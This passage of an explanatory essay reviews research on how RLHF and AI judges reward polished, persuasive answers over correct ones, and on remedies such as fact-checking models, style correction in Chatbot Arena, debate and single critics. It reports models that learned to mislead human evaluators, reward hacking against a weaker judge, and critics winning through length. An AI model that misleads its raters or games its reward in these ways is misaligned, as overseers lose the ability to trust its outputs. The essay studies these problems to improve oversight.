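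Raters tend to prefer the better-written answer even when it is usually wrong. It still wins 58% of pairs when it is right in only 30% of them, and it would lose most pairs only if it were wrong in more than five out of six. A reward model that scored only style would represent a 70% win rate for polished answers as a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With a penalty of β = 0.2 for moving away from the pretrained model, ideal RLHF would then raise the share of polished answers from 5% to 78%. A 58% win rate would raise it to 21%.

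It isn't clear which row is most realistic, and it probably depends on the kind of polish. The errors that Hosking and colleagues found tentatively suggest that technical vocabulary is a mildly good sign and assertiveness is a bad one.

They also offered some early evidence that RLHF encourages assertiveness. Raters found Llama 2 13B, which had been trained using RLHF with a large amount of human preference data, more assertive than other models they scored equally for quality. The least assertive model for its quality came from Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked. The models differed in many ways besides RLHF, so this comparison can't show what caused the difference in assertiveness.

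### Raters before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of RLHF on real evaluators. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, with a passage of about 5,000 tokens to consult, and ten minutes for each program.

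After RLHF, evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they judged to be right, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading task and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programming. The models hardly improved at either task. Evaluators spent at least as long on the answers written after RLHF, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the change. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

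The reading experiment had serious flaws, so it is weaker evidence for the feedback loop than it appears. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a critique and partial replication, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut each story to about 480 tokens, which left too little information to answer roughly 87% of the questions. The reward model received none of the story. In terms of the invented example, it could check 0% of the pairs and could reward only how convincing an answer sounded.

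Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the newer Llama 3.1 and gave both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

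The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem, because its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also provides little evidence about prose. Wen's results are better evidence of what happens when a reward can't track the truth than of how much ordinary RLHF misleads raters. They are still relevant to long essays, where raters can often check only a small part of the content.

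### Evidence from newer work

Nobody appears to have repeated Wen's human study with a recent model, but later experiments have found related problems. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterward, more than 80% of its responses received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, four kinds of misleading language became much more common, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims. The training caused both changes, but the comparison doesn't show whether evaluators liked the misleading language itself or something that came with it.

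The problem also arises when the rater is a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. Accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less and less related to whether the answers were right. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward and could not have known when to stop training.

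### Checking one claim at a time

The most direct remedy is to help raters check more of the content. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. Raters recruited online judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their verdicts were compared with those of more careful raters. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote among several raters 80.6%, and a model that searched the web and checked each claim 87.7%.

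The model was less reliable when its confidence was low. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where this was 62% or less, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the people also saw the quotations the model had found, accuracy rose to 91.3%, with about 29% fewer errors than the model made alone.

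What the raters saw made a large difference. These are individual raters' results on the 280 hard sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the model was right (%) | Accuracy when the model was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and quotations only | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86 | Significantly below 61.5 |

Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdict relied on the model too much, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out. Quotations alone helped when the model was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong. A model that explains its verdict in fluent prose can therefore help raters less than one that only supplies quotations.

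In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help. Quotations no longer improved accuracy on the hard sentences, and showing raters the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than raters without help.

Time also limits human oversight. Raters with access to the quotations judged about 15 of the harder sentences an hour, or four minutes each. At that rate, a 40-sentence essay would take more than two and a half hours. If the model's confidence was low for 15% of the sentences, as it was in the experiment, people would need to check only six, which would take about 25 minutes. But raters who check sentence by sentence would still approve a one-sided opinion column if every sentence in it were true.

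### Correcting for length and formatting

Instead of helping raters, a developer can estimate how much style affects their choices and subtract it. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group behind it, published a method by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The usual ranking gives each model a strength, b, that best explains the votes. They added terms for style:

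log-odds that A beats B = b_A − b_B + g × z

Here z is the difference in a style feature between two answers, and g is the estimated effect of that difference on votes. For length, z is the difference in token counts divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap gives a much larger z between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The other features are the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists.

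Suppose g for length is 0.8 and model A writes 300 tokens to model B's 100. Then z is 0.5, and length alone adds 0.4 to the log-odds of A winning. If A wins 60% of the votes, the method attributes its whole lead to length and gives the two models the same strength.

The correction changed the real ranking considerably. The smaller models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. Other leaderboards have since adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a correction that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

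None of these features measures prose quality. An elegant essay and a clumsy one can have the same length and no headings or lists, so the correction would treat them as equal in style. The features also need updating as models change. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* observed that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive and added emoji and emotional tone to the list.

It's also impossible to tell from the votes whether users favor long answers for their length or for the useful information in them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a correction may therefore remove some real quality, and they propose randomized trials to find out. The operators give the same warning about sentiment control, because better answers may also tend to have a more positive tone. In the first row of the invented example, removing the effect of polish would lower raters' accuracy by 8 points.

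### Rewriting answers in plain prose

A developer could also have a model rewrite both answers in the same plain style before raters see them. No published experiment appears to have tested whether this makes raters more accurate.

In the invented example, rewriting makes all answers equally polished, so raters' accuracy becomes 80% whatever it was before. This improves accuracy only if polish had been misleading. But plain prose might also make claims easier to find and check. Without a style cue, accuracy is 50% plus half the percentage of pairs that raters can check, so rewriting would have to increase that percentage from 60% to 76% to bring accuracy back to 88%.

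Rewriting is better justified in training than in evaluation. Raters who use polish as a cue also reward it, so RLHF will make all answers polished and the cue will disappear. Rewriting would remove the cue sooner, and the model would gain nothing by polishing its answers further.

The rewriting could introduce errors. A model that simplifies "the drug probably reduces mortality in older patients" to "the drug reduces mortality" has made the answer easier to read but less accurate. A careful procedure would keep every hedge and number and check that both versions make the same claims. Raters would still sometimes need to see the original, because users care how an answer reads.

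### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can reward a model for stating how sure it is, and this has improved calibration on problems a computer can check. The method is harder to use when human raters decide what counts as correct.

A standard reward for stated confidence is −(c − y)², where c is the model's confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, this reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being correct. If y instead records whether a rater approved the answer, it is highest when the model states its chance of approval. Suppose half the model's answers are right, and raters approve 90% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones, about the rate in Wen's reading task after RLHF. They approve 77.5% overall, so the model would learn to state 77.5% confidence when it is right only 50% of the time.

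This remedy therefore requires some answers that experts have checked thoroughly. A developer could train the model's confidence on those answers and hope the training carries over to other answers, including long essays.

Payments can also affect how confident raters say they are. Wen and colleagues paid programming evaluators $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one if they claimed 100% confidence, $4 and $2 if they claimed 75%, and $2 if they answered 50%. An evaluator who was guessing would earn, on average, $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by admitting ignorance. The researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers and warned against treating these ratings as true probabilities. A developer who wants raters to admit when they can't judge an answer would have to pay them differently.

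### When persuasive models help judges

The strongest reply to the worry about persuasive models comes from research on debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. If exposing a false argument is easier than defending one, better debaters should help the judge choose correctly.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could read them, and a tool marked whether each of their quotations appeared in the story. Other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning an adviser and 60% with no help.

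The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the judge, became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advisers did. The selection strengthened debaters' arguments more when they argued for right answers, and lone advisers' arguments more when they argued for wrong ones.

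If this holds generally, persuasive skill is useful to judges when they hear both sides but dangerous when they hear only one. Most raters in ordinary RLHF compare answers that don't respond to each other, which is closer to hearing from advisers than to judging a debate. Polish also matters less in a debate between two copies of the same model, because both write equally well.

The experiment favored truth in ways that many real tasks don't. Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. They also limited argument length, so judges never faced one long, eloquent case against a short one. The trend with persuasiveness came from model judges, and nobody tested it on human judges with debaters of varying strength.

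*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue most persuasively for positions that match their beliefs. This supports using debate for oversight as long as those beliefs are true. A model that learned a popular misconception from widely read essays might argue for it more persuasively than for the truth.

### Debates about facts and discoveries

Two later studies had human judges evaluate real-world claims. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19, argued by GPT-4o with access to references. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments, argued by Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often judges were right:

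| Study | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | Before lone adviser (%) | After lone adviser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

In the COVID-19 study, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a lone adviser argued against it. Debate left judges better calibrated than advice did, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335.

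The larger gain in the second study is less impressive than it looks because judges in the debate group happened to start well below the 50% they would get by guessing. The percentages imply that there were only about 92 judges in this group, so 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. In another group, debate raised accuracy from 52% to 63% before the judges discussed the question, but this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to confident ones brought accuracy to 65%.

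Other formats have been less successful. Jain and colleagues showed some raters two complete fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts, and these raters were no more accurate than raters without help. They may have ignored both. Debate has also had inconsistent effects on model judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

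### A single critic

A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model then judged the answer. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic reduced the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points without making it reject many more correct answers. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement.

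In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognizing right answers, and the judge tended to summarize its objections instead of checking them. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, but it suggests that developers could test two things before relying on critics, namely whether the critic recognizes errors better than the raters do and whether the raters check its objections.

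Kenton and colleagues used a critic during training, where a model has many chances to learn what sways the judge. One copy of the model solved each problem, another argued that the solution was wrong, and each received more reward when the judge agreed with it. Accuracy with the critic peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key. More importantly, it stayed near that peak.

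That success depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favored long text. Adversarial training can thus reward style, just as ordinary RLHF does. Limits of up to 150 words fixed the problem, but they may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error clearly enough for the judge to see it.
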